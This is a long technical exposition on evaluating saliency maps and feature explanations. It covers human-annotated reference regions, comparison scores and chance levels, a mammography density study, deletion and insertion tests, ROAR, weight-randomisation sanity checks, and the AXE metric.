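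Fomicheva and colleagues link the weak results on German–Chinese to low agreement among the annotators and to the large number of good translations. The second explanation is more likely, because agreement on the translated words was even lower for Estonian–English (0.45, against 0.55 for German–Chinese), yet most systems did very well there. Kappa and average precision are on different scales, so the published agreement can't be used to tell what a human would have scored in the competition. The organisers could have found out by scoring each annotator's marks against the merged marks of the others, much as the X-ray researchers scored their second group of radiologists.

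### Scoring well by learning the marks

The winner, NICT-Kyoto, came first on three of the four language pairs. It entered the constrained track, but it had trained its network on word labels that its own software produced by comparing machine translations with human ones. Fomicheva and colleagues call this a mixed approach. The network was therefore trained directly to find wrong words as well as to score sentences.

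IST-Unbabel submitted two entries and added real word labels to the training of the unconstrained one. Compared with the other entry, average precision rose from 0.74 to 0.85 for Estonian and from 0.78 to 0.84 for Romanian, the two languages for which those labels existed. It also rose for Russian–German but fell slightly for German–Chinese. The grade improved because the system got better at finding errors. Its explanations may also have become more faithful, since joint training can make the sentence score depend more on the incorrectly translated words, but agreement with the annotators cannot show whether that happened.

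On German–Chinese, NICT-Kyoto's sentence scores had a correlation of only 0.29 with the human ratings, yet its word ranking was by far the best, with an average precision of 0.68. CLIP-UMD had the highest correlation, 0.50, but an average precision of 0.40. If a sentence score barely correlates with translation quality, translation errors are unlikely to be its main cause, so a list of those errors is a doubtful explanation of the score. The narrow range of ratings for this language pair probably lowers all the correlations, which weakens this evidence. Fomicheva and colleagues also found that, across systems with different designs, accuracy on sentences did not predict success on words.

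The organisers say the competition tests plausibility. They also hope it helps explain how quality estimators reach their predictions, but the marks alone cannot do that.

The fixed answer left out other things too:

- Missing words. Russian has no articles, so a system may wrongly omit one when translating into German, and an annotator cannot highlight a word that is not there. Annotators could mark untranslated words in the original, but in this case the original has no such word either.
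- Severity. After the majority vote, a word that ruins the sentence counts the same as a minor slip.
- Good translations. Annotators marked nothing in translations they considered perfect, so the competition never tested explanations of a high score.

The X-ray benchmark has the same gap as the last item. A healthy lung has no finding to outline, but something in the image may still lead a network to classify it as healthy.

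### The same grade for two different networks

Rawal and colleagues object to fixed expected explanations in general. They propose a principle called *model relativism*, which means that a score should not always prefer the same explanation when the model changes. An expected explanation that depends only on the image violates this principle because it is the same for every network.

An X-ray might show a collapsed lung and the drain that doctors inserted to treat it. Radiologists outline the collapsed area. Network A relies on the collapsed area and network B relies on the drain, and both give the right diagnosis.

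| Map | Overlap with the outline | Right for network A? | Right for network B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed area | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Drain | 0.0 | No | Yes |

The scores in the overlap column are the same for both networks. For network B, the false map matches the radiologists' outline better than the true map and so scores higher, even though only the true map warns that the network may miss patients who have not yet been treated. A program that outlines collapsed lungs without access to either network would get excellent grades as an explanation method.

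Rawal and colleagues also find the problem in some answers that come from the model itself. Their example is a linear model with two features, whose weights serve as the expected explanation. Several common scores compare only the order and signs of the importance scores, so an explanation that ranks the first feature above the second gets full marks whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.98 or 0.99 and 0.01. Comparing the sizes of the numbers would correct this fault in the scores, but no change of score could correct the radiologists' outline, because it contains no information about the network.

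### Plausibility as a target

*Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) goes further, arguing that resemblance to human explanations is the wrong goal even for a faithful method. If a method describes the network accurately, the only way to make its maps look more like human explanations is to make the network reason more like a person. This may make the network less accurate, because networks and people learn and reason differently.

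Jin and colleagues also dispute that agreement with experts makes a map easier to understand. In their earlier study of brain tumours, neurosurgeons preferred maps that missed part of the expected region to maps that highlighted something outside it. The familiar regions were easier to interpret because the surgeons could fill in what the map left out, namely that the highlighted region shows contrast enhancement and that enhancement suggests a high-grade tumour. Jin and colleagues would therefore change the form of the explanation, for example by describing the highlighted region, but let its content differ from what a surgeon would say.

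To illustrate their argument about trust, suppose a model grades 100 tumours and gets 80 right. Method 1's map matches the experts' outline for all 100 tumours. Method 2's map matches it for 76 of the 80 correct grades and 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maps that match the outline | 100 | 80 |
| Correct grades among those with a matching map | 80 of 100 (80%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |

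Method 1 scores higher on plausibility, but its maps don't help a surgeon spot the 20 mistakes. With Method 2, a surgeon who rechecks every case with an odd map will look at 20 cases and find 16 of the mistakes. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how closely plausibility correlates with correct decisions, and using human marks as one step in that calculation.

The chest X-ray benchmark offers limited evidence on whether maps match the outlines better when the network is more confident. Across all findings, confidence and overlap had a weak positive rank correlation of 0.285. Part of this correlation may come from false alarms, since a map for an absent disease has no outline to overlap. When the researchers used the hit rate instead of overlap and included only X-rays on which the finding was present, they found a positive correlation for four of the ten findings. A sensible-looking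 map would therefore often give a doctor only weak evidence that the diagnosis is reliable.

### When the marks are a fair standard

These objections do not apply when the user wants the location itself. A translator who needs mistranslated words highlighted has no reason to care whether those words affected the sentence's score. The annotators' marks are then the right answer, and Eval4NLP is a good test of how well the systems detect errors. But Jin and colleagues want researchers to report such results as performance on the model's task and keep them out of comparisons between explanation methods.

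Human marks are also a reasonable expected explanation when the question is whether a network uses the same regions as experts, because a network that uses other regions should then get a low grade. The saliency method could also cause a low grade, but that is less likely if the method has already passed a test with planted features on similar X-rays. Jin and colleagues describe a related use, in which researchers test whether low agreement with human marks signals that a model has learned a misleading cue.

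To grade the saliency method, the task setter has to verify separately that the network relies on the marked region. DFKI's survey relays a recommendation to use only correct, confident predictions. This removes some unsuitable cases but does little to verify that reliance, because a classifier that relies on snow can correctly and confidently identify a wolf standing in it.

Covering the region is a more direct check. Suppose a network gives an X-ray a score of 0.85 for fluid around the lung. Covering the area that the radiologists outlined lowers the score to 0.30, but covering an area of the same shape elsewhere lowers it only to 0.80. The network depends on the outlined area for this X-ray, so a map that doesn't highlight it leaves out something important. If covering the outlined area had lowered the score only to 0.82, the outline would not be a suitable answer and the task setter should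 leave the X-ray out.

The check has the usual problem that no filling is neutral, and it does not show that the network uses only the outlined area. A map that highlights both the outlined area and a drain may still be right. After such a check, the marks justify penalizing a map that misses the region, but penalizing a map for highlighting something outside it requires another test of whether the network uses that too.

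## Scoring a saliency map against the expected one

Grading a saliency map against an expected region requires a rule for comparing them, whether the region comes from a planted feature or from people's marks. The map gives every pixel a number, while the region only separates pixels inside it from those outside. Researchers use several comparison rules, and each gives high scores to a different kind of map.

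### What each score rewards

- Pointing game: the hit rate from the chest X-ray benchmark, or how often the map's highest point falls inside the region. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced it as a test that needs little processing of the maps. One correct point is enough, and the rest of the map has no effect.
- Share inside: the positive importance inside the region divided by the positive importance in the whole image. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) calls it the energy-based pointing game, and Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call it relevance mass accuracy. A good map puts little importance outside the region, but it may put everything on one corner of it.
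- Intersection over union (IoU): the overlap score from the chest X-ray benchmark, which needs a threshold to give the map an edge. A good map covers the whole region and nothing else.
- Recall at top-k: the share of the region that appears among the map's *k* highest-ranked cells. Arras and colleagues set *k* to the size of the region, so a perfect map fills the top places with expected cells.
- Average precision: going down the ranking, note at each expected cell what share of the cells so far are expected, then average these shares. A good map ranks every expected cell above every other cell, by however small a margin.
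- Rank agreement: how well the order of the parts in the map matches the expected order. It needs an expected explanation that ranks the parts, as the FunnyBirds measurements do. A plain region does not rank them.

Arras and colleagues argue that IoU favours maps that fill the object's outline, although a classifier may use only part of the object. If a network recognises dogs by their faces, a faithful map gets a low IoU with an outline of the whole dog.

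### Two maps, one region

Consider an image divided into 36 cells, 4 of which make up the expected region. Each map distributes a total importance of 1.

- Map A puts 0.20 on a cell outside the region and 0.17, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.13 on the four expected cells. It spreads the remaining 0.20 evenly over the other 31 cells.
- Map B puts 0.30 on one expected cell and 0.10 on each of three cells outside the region. It spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over the other 32 cells, which include the last three expected ones.

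| Score | Map A | Map B | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0 (miss) | 1 (hit) | 0.11 |
| Share inside | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Recall at top 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.11 |
| IoU of the top 4 cells | 3/5 | 1/7 | 0.07 |
| Average precision | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Map A scores better than map B on every measure except the pointing game, where map B does better. For average precision, map A's expected cells rank second to fifth, which gives precisions of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Map B's first expected cell gives 1, but the other three tie for last place with 29 cells outside the region, so each gives only 4/36.

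Which map is better depends on how it will be used. B is better for inspecting only the brightest spot, and A is better for cutting out the relevant area. The definition "the map should mark these four cells" is therefore incomplete without a specified score.

Naming the score may not be enough either, because the IoU threshold can change which map scores higher. If the threshold is half of each map's peak, map A keeps five cells and scores 4/5, while map B keeps one and scores 1/4. At 90% of the peak, map A keeps only its wrong cell and scores 0, while map B still scores 1/4.

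The same thing happens with real methods. Excitation Backprop passes a class score back through a network's positive connections, and its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class". *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* reports an average hit rate of 85.1% for the contrastive version and 79.3% for the plain one, on one network and one collection of photographs. The researchers also drew boxes around the thresholded maps on ImageNet photographs and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the object's box was below 0.5. The contrastive version was wrong on 57.0% of these photographs and the plain one on 38.7%. This is probably because a contrastive map keeps the most distinctive parts of an object and loses the rest, which helps it point to the object but makes it worse at outlining it.

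Scores sometimes agree. In tests on vision-language models, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that share inside and IoU followed the same trend. But in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017), Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge showed that no single map predicting where people look in a picture does best on all the common scores for that task, even if it is based on the true distribution of people's gaze. They recommend deriving a separate map for each score from one underlying model. That works for a competition, but a doctor who gets one heatmap with a diagnosis needs the task setter to choose which score to use.

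### Order and size

Recall at top-k and average precision depend only on how the cells rank, so they ignore how much more important one cell is than another. The scores that Rawal and colleagues criticise for comparing only order and signs have the same limitation.

These scores treat the explanation and the expected explanation as two lists of features. Feature agreement is the share of the top-ranked features that appear in both lists. Rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position, and sign agreement requires it to have the same sign. Pairwise rank agreement counts the pairs of features that both lists put in the same order.

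One of Rawal and colleagues' linear models has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another has weights of 0.99 and 0.01. An explanation of 0.99 and 0.01 gets a perfect result on all of these scores for both models, although it gives only 1% of the weight to a feature that carries 30% in the first.

Rank scores can also penalize a trivial error. If the true weights are 0.51 and 0.49, an explanation of 0.49 and 0.51 is off by only 0.02 per feature but has zero rank agreement. An explanation of 0.99 and 0.01 is off by 0.48 per feature but has perfect rank agreement. A simple score that accounts for size adds up the smaller of the true and explained weights for each feature. An explanation of 0.99 and 0.01 then scores 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71 against the first of Rawal and colleagues' models and 1 against the second.

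Rawal and colleagues also object to this answer key because its weights are the same for every input. If a patient's value for a feature is exactly average, that feature contributes nothing compared with the average case, even if its weight is 0.7. Using the sizes of the weights in the score would not fix this.

The order of the values is enough when the recipient uses only the order, for example when a lender has to list the main reasons for refusing a loan. For most other purposes the size of the values matters, but scores that use size have the weakness of depending on the map's scale. Arras and colleagues tested some gradient methods with the gradients both squared and unsquared. Squaring positive values keeps their order but makes the high ones stand out. If both maps in the example are squared, map A's share inside rises from 0.60 to 0.69 and map B's from 0.34 to 0.72, so map B now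 scores higher.

A colour image adds another choice, because many methods give each pixel three values, one per colour channel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them and reported the best result for each method and score. This shows what each method can achieve, but a user cannot choose settings that way because, as they note, there is normally no score to tune against.

### The score that an uninformative map gets

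A map that gives all 36 cells equal importance puts 4/36, or 0.11, of its importance inside the four-cell region. If the region had 18 cells, the same map would score 0.50. A share of 0.60 is therefore more than five times the chance level for the small region but only slightly above it for the large one. Larger regions make every method look better, so an average score can rise just because the test images contain bigger objects.

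The object's position also affects scores, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* includes a control that always points at the centre of the image. On one collection of photographs, its hit rate was 69.5%, higher than the 68.1% that layer-wise relevance propagation scored on one of the networks. On a collection of more crowded scenes, the control scored only 27.7%. Some researchers now routinely include such controls. For example, *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) compares its method for explaining video classifiers with a centre map and a random map.

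Chance levels also differ between scores. In the translation competition run by Fomicheva and colleagues, the same random baseline for Estonian–English scored 0.25 on recall at top-k, 0.36 on average precision and 0.50 on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one. Average precision is higher than recall here because it rises a lot when a marked word lands near the top of a short list by chance.

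One correction is to compare the importance per unit of area inside the region with that outside. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, puts this ratio on a logarithmic scale and calls it the energy lift:

*energy lift = log₂ [(share inside / area inside) / (share outside / area outside)]*

A uniform map scores 0 for a region of any size, and each additional bit doubles the ratio. For map A, the ratio is (0.60/4) / (0.40/32) = 12, or 3.6 bits. Map B scores 2.0 bits. With a region of 18 cells, an inside share of 0.60 would score only 0.6 bits.

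The correction gives regions of different sizes the same zero point but not the same maximum score. Jaheen mixes 1% of a uniform map into every map to avoid taking the logarithm of zero when a map misses the region completely. With that addition, a perfect map scores 9.8 bits for the region of 4 cells and 7.7 bits for the region of 18. Smaller regions therefore allow higher scores, so a comparison between groups of images still has to account for region size.

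### Saliency maps in dense breasts

Jaheen used the energy lift to ask whether saliency maps find cancers less well in dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide tumours because it looks white on a mammogram, as many tumours do. If the maps are also worse for dense breasts, patients whose images are harder to read get less reliable explanations.

The data were 1,345 mammogram views from 751 patients, showing malignant lesions that radiologists had outlined. Of these views, 632 showed dense breasts and 713 showed non-dense ones. Jaheen trained three kinds of convolutional network (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-T) to distinguish malignant from benign lesions, and explained each view with a network trained without that patient's images. The maps came from Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and a version of occlusion that blurred a 12.5-millimetre window instead of covering it with grey.

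Jaheen scored the maps with the energy lift and with a pointing game in which a peak within 5 millimetres of the lesion counted as a hit. Grad-CAM's peak hit 58% of the lesions in non-dense breasts but 44% in dense ones. A random peak would have hit slightly more often in dense breasts, so chance does not explain the gap.

Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, also made up 58.7% of lesions in dense breasts and only 31.8% in non-dense breasts. Maps for calcifications scored 1.81 bits lower than maps for solid lumps. Dense breasts were also smaller. Jaheen therefore used a regression to compare views with similar lesion type, lesion area, breast area and a few other characteristics. A negative number in the table means the maps were worse in dense breasts.

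| Method | Energy lift gap, unadjusted | Energy lift gap, adjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, unadjusted | Hits per 100 cancers, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 bits | −0.15 bits | −14.1 | −7.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.62 bits | +0.10 bits | −10.4 | −3.7 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits | −12.7 | −6.8 |

After the adjustment, only occlusion had a statistically significant gap in energy lift, and most of that gap came from EfficientNet. This result depends on the regression's assumption that lesion type and the other characteristics affect all three methods equally, and a statistical check favoured dropping that assumption. Without it, the gaps were between −0.17 and −0.24 bits, and none was significant.

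Whether the adjustment is fair depends on why dense breasts have more calcifications in this collection. If dense tissue hides the lumps, so that radiologists mostly find the calcifications, then adjusting for lesion type removes part of the effect of density. Jaheen also tried adjusting only for characteristics that cannot result from density in this way, which gave Grad-CAM a gap of −0.51 bits. The adjusted gap measures whether maps are worse for comparable lesions, so the unadjusted gap is more useful to a hospital that wants to know how good its patients' maps are.

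As with the chest X-rays, the networks might also be at fault. Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue, did the same to areas of the same shape elsewhere, and compared how far the network's output fell. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, both before and after adjustment, so some of the maps that missed the lesion may have been faithful. The study used digitised film. Every view contained a lesion that a radiologist had found, so the study does not cover cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

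### Fixing the threshold, tolerance and pass mark

The task definition should first specify how to turn a method's raw output into a map, because these steps can change the result before it is scored. They include how to handle negative values, how to combine the colour channels, how much to smooth the map and what resolution to use. In one comparison in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026), scores for locating the object improved as the map's grid went from 4 by 4 to 14 by 14. The pointing game also needs a rule for ties. LIME gives every pixel in a segment the same value, so its highest point may be a patch of several hundred pixels. Counting a hit if any of them lies inside the region is much more generous than picking one at random.

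For IoU, there are three defensible ways to handle the threshold:

- Keep as many cells as the expected region contains, as *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) does for electrical signals. This leaves nothing to tune. It also makes IoU a restatement of recall at top-k, so reporting both adds no information.
- Calculate IoU at every threshold and use the area under the resulting curve, as *CE-FAM* (2025) does.
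- Choose the threshold on separate images with known regions, then leave it alone.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, show what can happen without such a rule when methods locate objects using networks trained only on image labels. Some earlier papers kept everything above 20% of the peak, another used 15%, and one chose its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results". Reported accuracy on bird photographs had risen from 49.4% to 62.3%. Choe and colleagues retested the oldest method, class activation mapping (a forerunner of Grad-CAM), and five later ones, giving each the same number of annotated images for tuning and its own best threshold. On average, each of the later methods did slightly worse than the oldest.

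Tuning on separate images lowers accuracy only slightly if the regions marked on those images are correct. For class activation mapping on bird photographs, *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) reports an accuracy of 70.4% when the researchers chose the model and the threshold on the test images themselves. Accuracy was 69.2% when they chose both on separate images with correct boxes, and 22.8% when the boxes came from one of the automatic generators they tried.

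The tolerance in a pointing game should be based on the resolution of the maps or the user's needs. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* allowed 15 pixels because some of the maps in the comparison were only 7 cells across. A tolerance also raises the chance level, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the region in the 36-cell image is a 2 by 2 square away from the edges. A tolerance of one cell turns it into a 4 by 4 square, so a random point hits 44% of the time instead of 11%. The task setter should therefore calculate chance with the tolerance included, as Jaheen did.

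A pass mark needs to be higher than an uninformative map could score, but no higher than a correct map could score. With 100 such images and no tolerance, random pointing gets 11 hits on average and has about a 3% chance of getting 18 or more. A pass mark of 18 would rule out random pointing, but if the objects are usually central, it must also exceed the score of a centre map.

The task setter can find the highest score a method can reach by reducing the expected region to the method's resolution and scoring the result. This limit depends on the region's position as well as its size. If a method can only mark blocks of 2 by 2 cells, a region that coincides with one block can get a perfect score. If a region of the same size and shape covers one cell in each of four blocks, the method does best by marking all 16 cells, for an IoU of 4/16 = 0.25. A pass mark of 0.5 would then fail even a method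 that located the region correctly.

Between these limits, the number should depend on how large an error the user can tolerate. Jaheen treated a gap between dense and non-dense breasts as practically zero if its 90% confidence interval lay within 0.5 bits of zero. This margin allows the ratio of importance inside and outside the lesion to differ by a factor of up to 1.41. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients both passed after the main adjustment. Judging by the published 95% interval, Grad-CAM's 90% interval reached about −0.47 bits, so Grad-CAM would have failed with a margin of 0.4. Jaheen does not explain why a factor of 1.41 is acceptable, and a radiologist might have chosen a different one.

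## Grading without an expected map

Many saliency maps have no expected region to compare them with, because nobody has planted a cue in the photographs and marks made by people may not match what the network uses. A task setter can then choose a property that a good explanation should have and measure it on the network itself. This works for any image and on the network people actually use, and the grade doesn't depend on a radiologist's expectations. Each of the common procedures still relies on an expected explanation, though, because it contains its own rule for what counts as important.

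### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test replaces the parts of an image in the order a saliency map ranks them, and records the network's score after each step. An insertion test starts with every part replaced and restores them in the same order. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses typical settings, replacing 1.8% of the pixels at a time with pixels from a heavily blurred copy until none of the original is left.

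Suppose the four quarters of a photograph show a dog's face, its body, a lawn and the sky. Map 1 ranks them in that order, and Map 2 ranks them lawn, face, sky, body. The table shows the network's score for "pomeranian" at each step and the area under each curve.

| Test and map | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
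| Deletion, map 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Insertion, map 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

A small area under the score curve is good for deletion and a large one is good for insertion, so map 1 wins both tests. The deletion test defines the important parts as those whose replacement lowers the score fastest. Four quarters can be ranked in only 24 ways, so the task setter could try every ranking before seeing any map and write down the winner as an expected map. The procedure determines that map even if nobody works it out.

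Which explanation scores best also depends on how the inputs are altered. Suppose a model computes 3*a* + *b*, and the input is *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. Setting *a* to zero changes the output by 3 and setting *b* to zero changes it by 5, so *b* matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 raises each input by 0.5 on average, which changes the output by 1.5 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so *a* matters more.

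Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models, the way pixels are "removed" determines which explanation methods get the best possible deletion score. If removing a pixel means setting it to zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, RISE and the gradient multiplied by the input all get the best score. If it means adding uniform noise, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do.

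The problem also occurs with deep networks. Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using 11 fillings that included noise, a single colour, local averages and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking varied greatly with the filling, on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. SRG, a score proposed earlier as a remedy, did not entirely solve the problem when they tested it with more methods and fillings.

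### Images unlike any the network has seen

The insertion ranking was much more stable across fillings. But on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the training data, as measured by the distance between their representation inside the network and that of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar images. An insertion test begins with nothing but filling, so a map scores well if restoring the pixels it ranks highest quickly makes the image recognisable to the network. The stable ranking may therefore mainly reflect how the network handles unfamiliar images, and Picard and colleagues do not take it as a sign that insertion is reliable.

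A better filling is hard to find because it should remove information without making the image strange. None of the existing fillings that Picard and colleagues tested did both. With most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when the filling covered the whole image, so an area that looks blank to a person can still influence a network's prediction.

Realistic fillings can fail differently, by restoring the evidence that the test removed. For the classifier that recognises wolves by snow, a program that paints in a plausible background replaces the snow with more snow. The "wolf" score hardly falls, so a map that correctly highlights the snow gets a bad grade. If the test removes the animal instead, the program paints snow there too, which adds evidence for "wolf".

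Picard and colleagues propose making a filling for each network by adjusting an image until the signals entering the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. This filling removed more information while staying closer to familiar images, so it is probably a better choice for comparing methods on one network. But it makes two networks harder to compare, because each gets a different filling and "removed" no longer means the same thing for both.

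### Removing and retraining

When a score falls on a strange image, it is unclear whether the network has lost information or is just confused. Hooker and colleagues raised this objection and proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR) as a solution:

1. Make a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of each image, such as the top 30% of pixels, with a neutral value.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images.
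4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the saliency method.
5. Repeat this for other shares and methods, and for random maps.

The new network is trained on images that contain the filling, so the filling is no longer unfamiliar input. The test takes a lot of computation, since five methods and five shares require 25 training runs even without repeats. It also redefines the important pixels as those that a newly trained network needs, whether or not the original network used them.

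Suppose tumours and a watermark both predict cancer in a set of X-rays, and the original network uses only the watermark. A correct map marks the watermark. ROAR then removes the watermark and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the tumours and remains accurate, so the correct map scores poorly. The score therefore depends partly on what else in the data predicts cancer, rather than only on what the original network uses.

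ROAR does not match the strictest data standard either, because it also credits suppressor variables. In the earlier example with *X1 = Y − X2*, where *Y* is −1 or 1 and *X2* is 1 or 3, a model given both measurements is always right. Without *X2*, a retrained model can determine *Y* only when *X1* is 0 or −4, which is half the time. When *X1* is −2, both values of *Y* are equally likely, so overall accuracy falls to 75%. An explanation that highlights *X2* therefore gets credit, even though *X2* alone carries no information about *Y*. Haufe and colleagues raise this objection to deletion tests, ROAR and a later variant called ROAD (Remove and Debias).

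### Randomising the weights

A different kind of test leaves the image alone and changes the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced it at a time when researchers often chose saliency methods by the look of their maps. The test has four steps:

1. Make a saliency map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers and make the map again.
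3. Do the same for the next layer down, and continue until all the weights are random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a saliency map stays the same when the network's learned weights are randomized, it cannot depend on what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation failed this test, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed.

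The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores, ignoring sign, stayed similar. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A doctor whose heatmap shows only the size of each score could therefore get nearly the same picture from a damaged network, while separate colours for positive and negative scores would reveal the difference.

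Part of this similarity comes from multiplying by each pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so the map for a white digit on a black background still shows the digit's shape.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for an image of a zero, most methods produced very similar maps for the properly trained network and the one trained on shuffled labels. Someone who saw only the second network's map could easily take it for a sensible explanation.

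The randomised-weights test requires an explanation to change when the network loses what it has learned. This requirement is reasonable but weak. A program that turned the network's weights into random dots would pass, because new weights would produce new dots. Gradients also pass the test on the model that adds *X1* and *X2*, although they give the suppressor as much weight as the informative feature. Adebayo and colleagues present their tests as sanity checks for rejecting methods.

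Passing a sanity check can still be mistaken for proof that a saliency map is right. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed a great deal after the weights were randomised, and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Methods are also now designed to pass the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies two existing methods. With one, the outline of a bird largely disappears when the weights are random, and with the other, the outline of a digit disappears when the network was trained on randomised data. These changes remove a known fault, but they do not show that the new maps are right for a trained network.

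The order of randomisation matters as well. When only the top layers are random, the lower layers still detect the edges and textures they learned, so a faithful map of the damaged network might resemble the original map. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises this top-down version, and Hedström and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. A task setter who uses the test needs to specify the order, the measure of similarity and how much change is enough.

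### Predicting the output from real cases

AXE, the test by Rawal and colleagues from the diabetes example, avoids strange inputs by using only existing records. It takes the *n* features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the *k* records most similar to the case on those features, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those records. The score is the share of cases predicted correctly. AXE therefore defines the important features as those that best help predict the model's output from similar cases.

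Rawal and colleagues show how AXE differs from a sensitivity test using a model that outputs 1 if *X1* is above zero and ignores *X2*. The data form four equal clusters, centred at (2, 2), (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (−2, −2), and the case to explain is at (2, 2). If the explanation ranks *X1* first, AXE uses records with *X1* near 2, nearly all of which have an output of 1, and the explanation scores about 1.0. If it ranks *X2* first, AXE uses records with *X2* near 2, which have mixed outputs, and the explanation scores about 0.5. These results held for every *k* they tried between 1 and 10,000.

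The sensitivity test, PGI, adds noise to the top features and measures the average change in the output. Changing *X2* has no effect, and changing *X1* has one only if the noise pushes it below zero. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, that happens about 2% of the time, so the right and wrong explanations get almost the same score. More noise separates the scores but makes the records less realistic. In further tests on lending and criminal justice data, PGI and its counterpart PGU, which adds noise to the lowest-ranked features, gave random explanations surprisingly good scores.

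AXE also did better than PGI and PGU at detecting explanations built to hide a protected attribute. Rawal and colleagues used ten models that relied on sex or race for real records but behaved differently on artificial ones, a known way to make LIME and SHAP produce false explanations. AXE scored the correct explanation above the false ones for all ten models, while PGI failed on three and PGU on seven. This is good evidence that AXE can detect this particular trick, but false explanations would be harder to detect if they named a feature strongly correlated with the protected attribute, because that feature would also predict the output well.

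The same limitation affects the January 2026 follow-up, in which Rawal and colleagues apply AXE to a *Rashomon set*, a group of models that make similar predictions but may work differently. They want explanations to show these differences so that people can choose between the models. But AXE receives only the records, the model's outputs and the explanation, so if two models give the same output for every record, any given explanation gets the same score for both.

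Suppose one lending model uses race and another uses postcode, in a town where each postcode contains only one racial group. Their decisions are identical, so AXE gives the explanation "race" full marks for both models. This conflicts with model relativism, the principle that a grade should depend on the model. Changing an applicant's race without changing the postcode would reveal the difference, but no such applicant exists in the data. The follow-up says that AXE can distinguish models if their predictions differ, a narrower claim than its title suggests. Its experiment repeats the ten tests from 2025 and does not include ordinary models that reach similar predictions through different features.

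AXE can also credit a suppressor, depending on how many features it uses, so that number is part of the definition too. In the example with *X1* and *X2*, if AXE uses only the top feature, ranking *X2* first gets 50%, no better than guessing. If it uses two features and the data include a third that is pure noise, the pair *X1* and *X2* gets 100%, while *X1* and the noise get about 75%.

### Searching for the highest score

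Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use a score both to define an explanation and to find it. Most property scores need only the input, the model and the explanation, so a program that has the input and the model can try different explanations and keep the one with the highest score. Zhou and Shah call such a score solvable.

They used a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Their scores were averaged versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which correspond to deletion and insertion for words:

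*comprehensiveness = average of f(x) − f(x without the top l words)*

*sufficiency = average of f(x) − f(only the top l words)*

The average runs over every *l* from zero to the sentence's length. The goal of the search was to maximize comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

A sentence of average length, 19 words, has about 10¹⁷ possible word rankings, far too many to try. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which tries every word in first place and keeps up to 100 of the best partial rankings. It then extends each of these with every remaining word, keeps the best again, and repeats until all the words are ranked. This works because each step's contribution depends only on the words ranked so far. The search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Even when it kept only one partial ranking, it beat LIME on the target score in less than a tenth of the time.

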